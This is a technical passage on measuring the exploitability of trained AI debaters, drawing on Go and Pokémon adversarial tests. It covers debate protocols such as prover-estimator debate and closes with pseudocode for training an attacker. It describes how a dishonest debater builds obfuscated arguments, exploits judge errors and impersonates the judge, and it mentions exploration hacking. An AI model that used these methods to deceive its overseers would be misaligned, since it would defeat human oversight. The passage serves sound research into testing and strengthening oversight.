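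Every defence worked well against the attackers it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers in the series. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but new attackers kept beating the defences, often with a small fraction of the defender's training compute. Replaying old attacks against a repaired system can therefore be very misleading. After each repair, researchers need to train a new attacker against the repaired system.

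The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of its games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and more training didn't help it. But a win rate this low may reflect a poor attacker. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did rather badly against that round's KataGo, which made the defence seem to be working, but the last attacker in the series later beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that those three versions had been no more robust than the final one.

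### Recent tests, including a Pokémon agent

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability only for medium-sized games and still relies on matches for the largest ones.

Researchers who do train attackers now often train more than one. The method in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with up to thousands of agents, is to freeze every agent except one and produce three different replacements for that one. Two come from different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the third greedily follows a learned estimate of each action's value. The study reports the best replacement's gain and calls it a lower bound. This is sensible because each attacker gives a valid bound and the highest is the closest to the truth. (The highest of several noisy results also tends to be a lucky one, so it is worth measuring the winning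 attacker again in new games.)

*Beyond Reasoning* trained a separate attacker for each seat in three-player Liar's Poker. The attackers earned about 1.0 per round against a barely trained version of the agent, Solly, and about 0.25 against much later versions. This decline suggests that training makes Solly harder to exploit, but it could also mean that the remaining weaknesses are too hard for this kind of attacker to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers trained against several frozen agents until the attackers stopped improving. They won more than half their games against every agent, and more than 90% against one agent whichever side they played, so none of the agents was close to an equilibrium.

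The clearest recent contrast between matches and attacks comes from Pokémon. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for the official doubles format, in which each player controls two Pokémon at a time and both players choose their moves simultaneously. As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player is at a disadvantage, so on each turn the agent computes probabilities for its possible moves and draws a move at random from them. These probabilities form an approximate equilibrium, meaning that an opponent could gain little from knowing them.

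Yu compared this agent with a version that used the same neural network but a simpler search method, in which each side keeps its own tally of which moves have worked and doesn't aim for an equilibrium. The simpler version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the equilibrium version, practically a tie, and did better against a basic scripted opponent (85.5% versus 78.5%).

Yu then tested both agents against an opponent that adapts to them, a form of local best response. On each turn, the opponent sees the probabilities from which the agent will draw its move, but not the move itself, and picks the best reply. It won 83.6% of 256 games against the simpler version and 49.6% against the equilibrium version. This difference had not shown up in more than two thousand games between the two agents.

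The equilibrium version was only this robust when it randomised. When Yu had it always play its most likely move, the adapting opponent won 77.7% of games. The rule an agent uses to turn its probabilities into moves is therefore part of the strategy under test, and researchers have to freeze it along with the weights. For a language model, this includes the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words.

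The adapting opponent reads probabilities that the agent computed using its own hidden reserves, so it may have more information than a legal opponent could, and 83.6% may be somewhat too high as a bound. It also evaluates positions with the agent's own calculations, so it shares the agent's mistakes about which positions are good. For example, Yu reports that the network's evaluations are consistently too optimistic early in the game. The 49.6% therefore shows that the agent randomises well given its own evaluations, but an opponent with more accurate ones might still beat it.

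### What changes when the moves are text

The lower-bound proof and the argument that a frozen opponent leaves a single-agent problem don't depend on the size of the game or the form of its moves. Both apply to a frozen debater as long as the judge also stays fixed, so researchers could use plain reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

Local best response and ISMCTS-BR are harder to apply to debate because they choose from a list of legal moves. Lisý and Bowling's attacker compared at most a few dozen bets, and a Go board has 361 points, but nobody can list every possible statement in a debate. An attacker could generate a few candidate statements and search among those. The lower bound would still hold, since an attacker that considers only twenty statements is a legal attacker, but the bound could be far too low. Even in Pokémon, where the list of moves is finite, Yu's agent considers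 only a shortlist of its opponent's options, and on 36% of the turns that Yu could check, human opponents chose a combination of moves that wasn't on the shortlist.

Tseng and colleagues count Go's limited set of legal moves among the reasons it should be relatively easy to build a robust system for the game. Debate has no list of legal moves, so there are far more possibilities for the attacker to search and the debater to prepare for.

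The other difference is that the rules of Go settle who won, whereas a judge can be wrong. An attacker trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes wherever that is easier than finding a lie the debater can't refute. Its win rate is still a lower bound on the debater's exploitability in the game as that judge scores it, but some of the wins may come from the judge's mistakes rather than from lies the debater failed to refute.

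## What exploitability means for a pair of debaters

When Alice and Bob swap seats after every debate, the game value is a 50% win rate, as in any win-or-lose game where the players take each seat equally often. The amount by which an attacker's win rate exceeds 50% is therefore a lower bound on the frozen debater's exploitability.

Some formats also give both debaters the same role. In *Writeup*, an account of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had both debaters argue at the same time, each building a case and attacking the other's. The researchers were concerned that speaking first or last, or attacking rather than defending, might otherwise be an advantage.

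### When only one side gives an answer

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer answers the question and the critic argues that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge eight times whether the proposer's answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

The proposer and critic do different work, so there is no reason to expect them to split the votes evenly. A good proposer might win 95% of the votes against any critic on easy questions, while even the best proposer might win only 30% on hard ones. The game value depends on the questions, the judge and the rules, and nobody knows it in advance.

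The way around this is the same as in poker. Write *u*(P, C) for the share of votes that the frozen proposer P wins against the frozen critic C. Researchers train a new proposer P′ against C and a new critic C′ against P, then measure how much each improves on the current pair:

new proposer's gain = *u*(P′, C) − *u*(P, C)

new critic's gain = *u*(P, C) − *u*(P, C′)

Adding the gains cancels the current pair's result and leaves *u*(P′, C) − *u*(P, C′). This equals the pair's NashConv if P′ and C′ are exact best responses. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on the NashConv.

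Suppose the measurements come out as follows, as percentages of all questions:

| Proposer | Critic | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 55% | 5% | 60% |
| New | Frozen | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| Frozen | New | not recorded | not recorded | 55% |

The new proposer gains 0.12 and the new critic gains 0.05, for a total of 0.17. An attacker that played both roles equally often would win 72% of the votes as proposer and 45% as critic, an average of 58.5%. This is 8.5 percentage points above 50%, which is half of the 0.17 total.

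The game value does not have to lie between 55% and 72%, because the trained attackers may not be exact best responses. A stronger critic might cut the frozen proposer to 30%, and the game value could then be 40%. The corresponding figures for the poker program Cepheus did bound the value of its game, because they were calculated with exact best responses.

The most worrying change in the table, which the sum also doesn't show, is that the judge accepted false answers on 20% of questions after the attack, up from 5% before it. This 15-point rise is larger than the new proposer's gain because the share of questions on which the judge accepted a true answer fell by 3 points. The proportion of accepted answers that were false rose from one in twelve before the attack to more than one in four with the new proposer.

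A different attacker could have reached 72% with 67% true answers and 5% false ones. Its gain would also be 0.12, but only because it was better at answering the questions. Another attacker might have 40% true answers and 20% false ones accepted. It would gain nothing over the frozen proposer, even though it won with four times as many false answers.

The new critic's 5 points are just as ambiguous. It may have exposed all the false answers that the frozen critic missed, or it may have persuaded the judge to reject true ones.

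### Judge reward and lies that win

These examples call for two separate measures. Exploitability in judge reward is the summed gain that exact best responses would achieve:

max over P′ of *u*(P′, C) − min over C′ of *u*(P, C′)

Exploitability in lies that win counts only false answers. Let *L*(P, C) be the probability that the proposer's answer is false and the judge accepts it. The measure is the largest rise that any proposer could produce against the frozen critic:

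max over P′ of *L*(P′, C) − *L*(P, C)

In the example, the first measure is at least 0.17 and the second is at least 0.15.

Researchers can estimate exploitability in judge reward from the verdicts alone. To estimate exploitability in lies, they also need to know which answers are false, and that is hard for anyone to tell on the questions people most want debate for. Kenton and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems with reference answers, which they kept out of the debaters' training. They checked only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counted as true.

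To track the judge, they count true answers accepted (*TP*), false answers accepted (*FP*), false answers rejected (*TN*) and true answers rejected (*FN*). They combine the counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Suppose the judge in the example also rejected true answers on 10% of questions for the frozen pair and on 8% with the new proposer. The coefficient then falls from 0.68 to 0.40 under attack. But it would also fall to 0.40 if a critic reduced the share of questions on which the judge accepts the frozen proposer's true answers from 55% to 36% and changed nothing else. A fall in the coefficient is good evidence that the judging has gone wrong, but researchers have to look at the four counts to see whether the judge is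 accepting more false answers.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a related measure of how far a set of rules favours truth-telling. They call it the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

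Sudhir and colleagues object to the more common practice of measuring the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the agent says. In their trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be highly accurate while providing no oversight. The protocol's agent score difference is zero, because the judge believes a lie as readily as the truth. The frozen pair's 5% of accepted lies in the example could mislead in the same way. The figure might be low because the critic catches lies, or only because the proposer seldom tells them.

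Unlike exploitability in lies, the agent score difference compares a lie with the truth on the same question. If the truth wins 80% of the time and a lie wins 60%, lies win often, but a proposer that knows the truth still does better by telling it. This affects how researchers should reward an attacker. An attacker rewarded only for false answers that the judge accepts will tell the lie anyway. One rewarded for every accepted answer has reason to lie only where a lie is more likely to win than the truth, or where it can't find the truth. The first attacker gives a better estimate of how often a determined liar could win. The second is probably a better guide to what more debate training would teach the proposer.

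The benchmark also prompts existing models to argue for a false answer rather than training them to. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating dishonest behaviour reasonably well. A trained attacker might find lies that a prompted model would never produce, so a favourable score on the benchmark is weaker evidence than a failed attack of the same size.

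### Why an attack succeeds

An attacker that claims 2047 is prime may win because the frozen critic never mentions that 2047 = 23 × 89. Researchers can check this by adding the factorization to the transcript themselves. If the judge then rejects the claim, a refutation existed and the critic failed to give it.

If the judge still accepts the claim, the attacker has won through a judge exploit. For example, it may have answered the factorization with several emphatic paragraphs that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that proposers trained without a critic learned an even cruder trick, inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Researchers can test for such exploits by rewriting the attacker's case in plain prose, keeping its claims the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

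A new critic can win with a spurious attack on a true answer. Suppose the proposer says that 2039 is prime and shows that no prime up to 43 divides it. The critic objects that the proposer never checked 47. That check is unnecessary because 47² is 2209, so if 47 divided 2039, the other factor would be smaller than 47 and the proposer would already have found a prime divisor. But the objection sounds careful, and if the judge rejects the answer because of it, the critic gains reward by making the judge less accurate. Experiments with trained critics have produced many spurious attacks.

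Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a critic points out a real gap in the argument for a true answer. If the judge is supposed to consider only the final answer, rejecting it is a mistake, even though the criticism was fair.

The remaining possibility is that the attacker's lie has a flaw which no feasible debater could find.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they ran into when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which a few steps were wrong but it was very hard to say which ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater's best reply is that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

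Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors, meaning factors other than itself. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X of a suitable size, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of the claims must be false, and the honest debater can know this without knowing the factors, because quick tests show whether a number is prime. But to win, the honest debater has to say which claim is false. Anyone who could always tell whether the first claim was false could find a factor in about a thousand steps by trying values of X and halving the range each time. Factoring numbers like this is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty.

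The honest debater could try to prove that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof has a mistake somewhere, using almost the same words the honest debater just used. The judge sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a flaw but can't point to one.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, the judge would have to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Until the judge found the wrong step, the argument would look the same as an honest one of the same length.

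Changing what the judge assumes doesn't solve the problem either. Barnes and colleagues had the judge treat an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so obfuscated arguments won. If the judge made the opposite assumption, a dishonest critic could defeat any long honest argument just by claiming it contained a hidden mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also be useful to the argument and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends it with another claim chosen the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, this tends to produce relevant false claims that the opponent can't identify, and with enough of them a debater can support almost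 anything.

It is unclear how serious this is in practice. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a very large number. They were more worried about physics, where they thought they could write a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. But Barnes said on AXRP that they hadn't firmly established this by experiment, and had instead written a number of such arguments and judged them by eye.

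Obfuscated arguments also limit what exploitability measured in judge reward can show. If no feasible critic can refute a lie, telling it is part of the best feasible play. Two debaters could then have zero exploitability against every feasible opponent and still give false answers that the judge accepts. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a debate protocol to ensure that debaters are honest when both play their best responses, and that this still holds when their computing power is realistically limited.

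### Training a new critic on the winning lie

When an attacker has found a lie that wins, researchers can train a new critic to defeat that attacker. They freeze the attacker, keep the same judge and rules, and set aside some of the attacker's lies for testing. They also need true answers to check that the critic has learned to refute lies and not just to win.

Suppose the judge accepts every test lie when the frozen critic replies, but only 20% of them when the new critic replies. If the judge still accepts true answers about as often as before, the new critic has found refutations that the frozen one missed. If the judge now accepts only 25% of true answers, down from 90%, the new critic has probably learned a spurious attack that works on true answers as well as lies.

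If a new critic wins by refuting the lie, this shows that the frozen critic missed a refutation, and more or better training might repair it. If the lie is an obfuscated argument, the rules of the debate have to change. But a new critic's failure doesn't prove that no refutation exists. The new critic may have needed more training, or it may have the same gaps as the frozen critic, especially if both started from the same model.

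The judge may also be the obstacle. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers to set its reward. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for the accuracy of its own verdicts, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's feedback may have been too noisy, or that the judge's verdict was hard to change.

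The new critic's conclusion is therefore worth recording along with whether it wins. If the critic finds the flawed step and the judge ignores it, the judge is at fault. If the critic recognises that the answer is false but can't locate the mistake, the debater's argument looks more like an obfuscated one. If the critic thinks the false answer is true, researchers can't learn anything about the argument from its failure.

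A weak critic may be a common reason for failure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate on coding and logic problems with a setup in which the judge hears only one side. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than a judge who had read only the proposer's opening statement.

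A critic may also know the refutation but not have room to explain it. In Barnes and colleagues' debates, a debater's whole argument had to fit into 250 characters. One physics question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, and a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the air together. Pointing this out within the limit was difficult and often didn't work. Researchers who suspect a similar problem can repeat the debate with a higher limit. If the critic then wins, the lie was refutable, but not under the original rules.

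### The average question and the worst one

All the figures so far are averages over a set of questions, and different patterns can give the same average. In the worked example, winning lies became 15 points more common. The attacker might have raised its chance of winning with a lie by 15 points on every question. Or it might have gone from never winning with a lie to always winning with one on 15% of the questions, with no change on the rest. The worst-question figure, which is the largest rise on any one question, is 0.15 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the attacker gained a lie that always wins on only one question in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.0001, which no ordinary test would detect.

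Theorists make the same distinction. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees honest answers only on average, so trained debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. They propose a protocol under which honesty is the best policy on every question.

For real models, researchers can estimate a separate figure for each question by sampling. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, generated 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and had a judge score every combination. Write *J*(*a*, *c*) for the judge's confidence in answer *a* after reading critique *c*. In the ideal version of the game, the proposer gives the answer that holds up best against its strongest critique, which has the value

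max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)

Invented scores for a single question show what this can add:

| Answer | Score after the frozen critic's usual reply | Score after the strongest critique found |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Lie A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Lie B | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Both lies beat the true answer when the frozen critic gives its usual reply. Lie A loses once someone gives the right critique, so the critic missed a refutation. Lie B still wins against all 50 sampled critiques. It might be an obfuscated argument or a judge exploit, or the sample might have been too small to include a refutation.

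Arcadia's results also show why looking at questions one by one is useful. Selecting stronger critiques did not clearly change the proposer's overall accuracy, but it had a significant effect on some individual questions. The experiments covered only 28 questions, chosen mostly because the model found them hard, so they can't show how common such questions are.

Worst-question figures are much noisier than averages, because each depends on only a few verdicts. With eight independent votes, as in Kenton and colleagues' setup, a lie that the judge accepts half the time will win all eight about once in 256 tries. If an attacker told lies like this on 10,000 questions, around 39 of them would appear to win every time. Researchers would need to collect fresh votes on those 39 before treating any of them as the worst case.

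## What debate's honesty theorems assume about best responses

Theorists have proved that honest answers win at equilibrium in several debate protocols. Such a theorem applies to a pair of trained debaters only if the pair is close to the kind of equilibrium it describes. Researchers can use an attacker to look for departures from that equilibrium, but which debater they should freeze depends on the kind of equilibrium.

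### Nash, Stackelberg and dominant strategies

The equilibrium defined earlier, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers test for it by attacking each side of a trained pair in turn. If the pair is at equilibrium, the gain from each attack should be close to zero.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. Suppose Alice has to announce how often she will throw each shape in rock-paper-scissors. If she announces rock half the time and the other shapes a quarter each, Bob always throws paper, and she loses an average of 0.25 points a game. Her best option is to announce each shape a third of the time, which makes her break even on average.

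If researchers freeze Bob at "always paper", a new Alice can beat him every time with scissors. This is not evidence against a Stackelberg equilibrium, because Bob, as the follower, would have seen Alice switch to scissors and thrown rock. Bob only has to play a best response to the Alice he faces, so the right test is to freeze Alice and train a new Bob. Testing whether Alice could have committed to something better takes much more compute, because each alternative Alice needs a newly trained Bob.

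A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. For example, if two players each write down a number from one to ten and the higher number wins, writing ten is dominant, so there is no need to train an attacker to check whether it is safe.

### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves its main result for a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Its target is the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the false step. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), let an honest debater win with modest computation even against a far more powerful liar, but the debaters had to write out the whole argument. The newer protocol again follows a single path:

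1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the previous two steps for it.
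5. At the end, the judge rules directly on the one claim that is left.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. After that, she bets on inconsistencies in Bob's estimates. Suppose Bob said that a claim was 70% likely, and his new estimates for its parts imply 95%. Alice gains in proportion to the 25-point difference if she had called 70% too low, and loses the same amount if she had called it too high. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

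In the RSA-2048 example, suppose Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false claim. Now he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his view that the number has factors and gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. If she picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

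But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick. Suppose Alice is talking about a number that is prime, so all ten claims are true. Bob could give the same probabilities. He would be completely wrong about the number but only 10 points off on each range, which leaves Alice little to win.

The paper therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · δ of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the majority decides, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. (The original preprint defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects it.)

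The other condition is provability, meaning that Alice must be able to answer the main question and every subquestion her argument might lead to.

If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, then at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice leads, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The tolerance ε limits both how often the conditions may fail and how far each player may be from its best play.

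### Reading honesty from Alice's payoff

The proof shows what developers must know about Bob to tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. It is easiest to follow with payoffs rescaled so that an honest Alice earns 1 against an honest Bob. Let *m* be the share of questions the trained Alice answers wrongly.

1. An honest Alice could earn at least 1 − 2ε against any Bob. This uses stability and provability.
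2. Some Bob could hold the trained Alice to 1 − *m* + ε. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.
3. The trained Bob is within ε of a best response, so the trained Alice earns less than 1 − *m* + 2ε.
4. The trained Alice is within ε of the best a leader can do, so she earns more than 1 − 3ε.

Therefore 1 − 3ε < 1 − *m* + 2ε, which gives *m* < 5ε. If ε is 0.01, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

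A developer who has measured Alice's payoff doesn't need to assume that she plays well, because the measurement replaces that assumption. Nothing replaces the assumption about Bob. Write *R* for Alice's measured payoff and *g* for the amount by which the best available Bob would reduce it. Then

*m* ≤ 1 − *R* + ε + *g*

Suppose *R* is 0.98 and ε is 0.01. If *g* is also 0.01, Alice is wrong on at most 4% of questions. If *g* is 0.3, that bound rises to 33%.

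In the worst case, the payoff contains no information. If Bob is certain of whatever Alice answers, perhaps because both debaters come from the same model and share the same mistakes, Alice always collects her full starting reward. She can then call each of Bob's estimates about right and so place no bets, which leaves her payoff at 1 even if every answer she gives is false.

So the relevant test is to freeze Alice and train a new Bob against her. Training a new Alice against the frozen Bob may well uncover lies that win, but this would show that Bob needs retraining before he faces the new Alice, not that the present Alice is lying.

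Training a new Bob against Alice gives only a lower bound on *g*. If the new Bob cuts Alice's payoff by 0.2, then *g* is at least 0.2. To conclude from the inequality that Alice is honest, the developer needs to know that *g* is at most some small number.

The quantities are also tiny before rescaling. An honest Alice earns 1/ρ^(*d*+1) per debate, where *d* is the number of times the debate moves from a claim to one of its subclaims. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1/256 of a point, while a debater can win or lose up to a whole point on the last bet alone. A *g* of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.00004 points. Even if the payoff of a single debate had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a developer would need about 6.5 million debates to reduce the standard error to that level.

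A low payoff is safe but ambiguous, because Alice may be lying, may be honest but have only unstable arguments, or may not know the answers to her own subquestions.

### Whether training finds a good enough Bob

The proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to build him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, then adjusts his estimates each time Alice has a way to tell them from the truth, until she has none. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so the procedure "cannot be run", as the paper notes. In practice, training has to find such a Bob without the true answers.

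The paper describes Bob's computational effort as comparable to Alice's, but the upper bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee is therefore most useful for arguments that split into only a few subclaims per round.

For actual training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Bob is already close to a best response whenever Alice learns from a debate.

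Barnes commented on the forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the mathematics but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, look at the gap between a winning strategy that exists and one that a debater can find. Their debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and learn only from verdicts. A debater's regret is the number of debates that it lost but could have won. Lechner and colleagues prove that

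wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret

Whenever the proposer gives a wrong answer, either the proposer loses a debate it could have won by giving the right answer, or the critic loses a debate it could have won.

One of their toy games shows what happens when the critic doesn't look for refutations. The debaters repeatedly debate the same question, and the proposer keeps its answer and argument until it loses. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a refutable argument, winning, and repeating them forever. If the critic always argues the opposite side, the same proposer finds the right answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

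The compliant critic counts as optimal if its designers judge critics by their worst-case losses, because every critic loses every debate against a proposer who is always right and argues perfectly. Its weakness shows only when it is compared with the best reply to the proposer it actually faces.

### The equilibrium in the UK safety case

Buhl and colleagues need the same assumption about best responses in their safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. The system is an agent that does research inside an AI company, and they have prover-estimator debate in mind. They argue that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent rarely gives wrong answers at any such equilibrium, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

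A theorem about honesty can support only the second of those claims. It doesn't apply to debaters who are far from equilibrium. A local equilibrium isn't enough either, because the proof compares the trained Bob with every Bob of the permitted size, including those that small changes to his weights would never reach, and *g* could still be large there.

On the step from a local to a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as mostly a hunch, and they leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

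To rule out exploration hacking, they want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One idea is to estimate what further training should be able to reach by sampling many replies from a trusted model and keeping the best. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would earn. They also propose training Bob further with Alice held fixed, which is the same test needed for the payoff argument. They strongly expect that researchers will also need new methods for looking inside the models, and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees.

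These guarantees would be useful only with a reliable judge. If the judge rewards the wrong answers, a debater that explores more thoroughly may get better at producing them.

The theorem guarantees honesty only on average. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and restrict the argument to settings where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome.

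### A fixed procedure for Bob

Li and colleagues obtain their guarantee for each question by giving Bob a procedure that doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she must also state an answer to each one. The parties agree in advance on a rule, such as a majority vote, that turns these answers into a conclusion.

Bob first calculates the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. It is the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable, assuming that Alice's answers are true. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level of the recursion, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

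For example, suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support a claim, and the claim counts as true if more than half do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false statement, without knowing which ones are false. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, one false statement about a paper could change the conclusion. The sensitivity would be 50, and Bob could reject the argument as too fragile.

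With a limit of ρ and *d* levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever Alice does. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. A false answer has at least a 95% chance of losing at least once in 191 debates on the same question.

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides. This is slightly too strong for Bob in a single debate, because if he happened to know which subclaim was false, he would do better by picking it. The difference becomes negligible with enough repetition. Bob's guarantee still holds against every Alice, including one trained specifically to beat him.

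This means developers only need to check that Bob follows the procedure, not that he is close to a best response. For a simple rule like a majority vote, they could replace him with an ordinary program, which would leave no trained critic whose missed refutations an attacker could exploit. Training a new Alice would still be useful, because if she got many more true answers accepted, the frozen Alice must have been failing to find arguments that were stable enough.

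Li and colleagues also expect training to reach dominant strategies much more easily than Stackelberg equilibria, although their paper contains proofs and no training experiments.

The judge has to do more in return. People must be able to verify that the agreed rule gives the right conclusion when all the answers to the subclaims are right. The judge also has to rule many times on each question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid these repeated rulings if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not analyse. To be right with probability 1 − δ, such a protocol needs at least (1 − 2δ) · ρ^*d* judgements on an argument whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every level. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 58.

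Those judgements must also be correct. If the judge made random mistakes on 1% of them, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of her 191 debates, so a rule that rejects her after one loss would reject most true answers. Asking for several judgements on each final claim would help with random mistakes, but not with mistakes the judge makes every time. A dishonest Alice could exploit those consistent mistakes by building her argument so that its false subclaims are ones the judge gets wrong.

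## How to train an attacker against frozen debaters

A complete test of trained debaters includes building the attacker, measuring what it wins, and finding out why it wins. In proposer-critic debate, with a new proposer attacking a frozen critic, the steps are:

1. Freeze the proposer, the critic and the judge, along with their prompts, sampling settings and word limits.
2. Collect questions with known answers and divide them into a training set, a selection set and a test set.
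3. Decide which role to attack.
4. Choose a model to start the attacker from.
5. Train the attacker against the frozen debater, with a reward based on the judge's verdicts.
6. Measure its results on the test questions, starting every debate from the question.
7. Work out why each lie won: a missed refutation, a judge exploit or an obfuscated argument. (For an attacking critic, also look for spurious attacks.)
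8. Freeze the attacker and train a new critic on the winning lies to see which of them it can refute.

In pseudocode:

```
freeze(proposer, critic, judge, prompts, sampling, limits)
train_q, select_q, test_q = split(questions with checked answers)

for start in [copy of debater, base model, other model family]:
    for seed in 1, 2, 3:
        attacker = copy(start)
        until the budget runs out:
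            for q in sample(train_q):
                with probability beta: pos = saved mid-debate position on q
                otherwise:             pos = q with nothing said yet
                debate = play(attacker, critic, pos, limits)
                r = share of judge votes for the attacker
                reward = r if the attacker's answer is false, else 0
            update(attacker)
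        save(attacker)

best   = saved attacker with the most accepted lies on select_q
before = accepted lies, frozen proposer v. critic, on test_q
after  = accepted lies, best v. critic, on test_q
report after - before

causes = classify(winning lies)
new_critic = train(copy of critic, against frozen best,
                   on winning lies and true answers)
```

### The target and the questions

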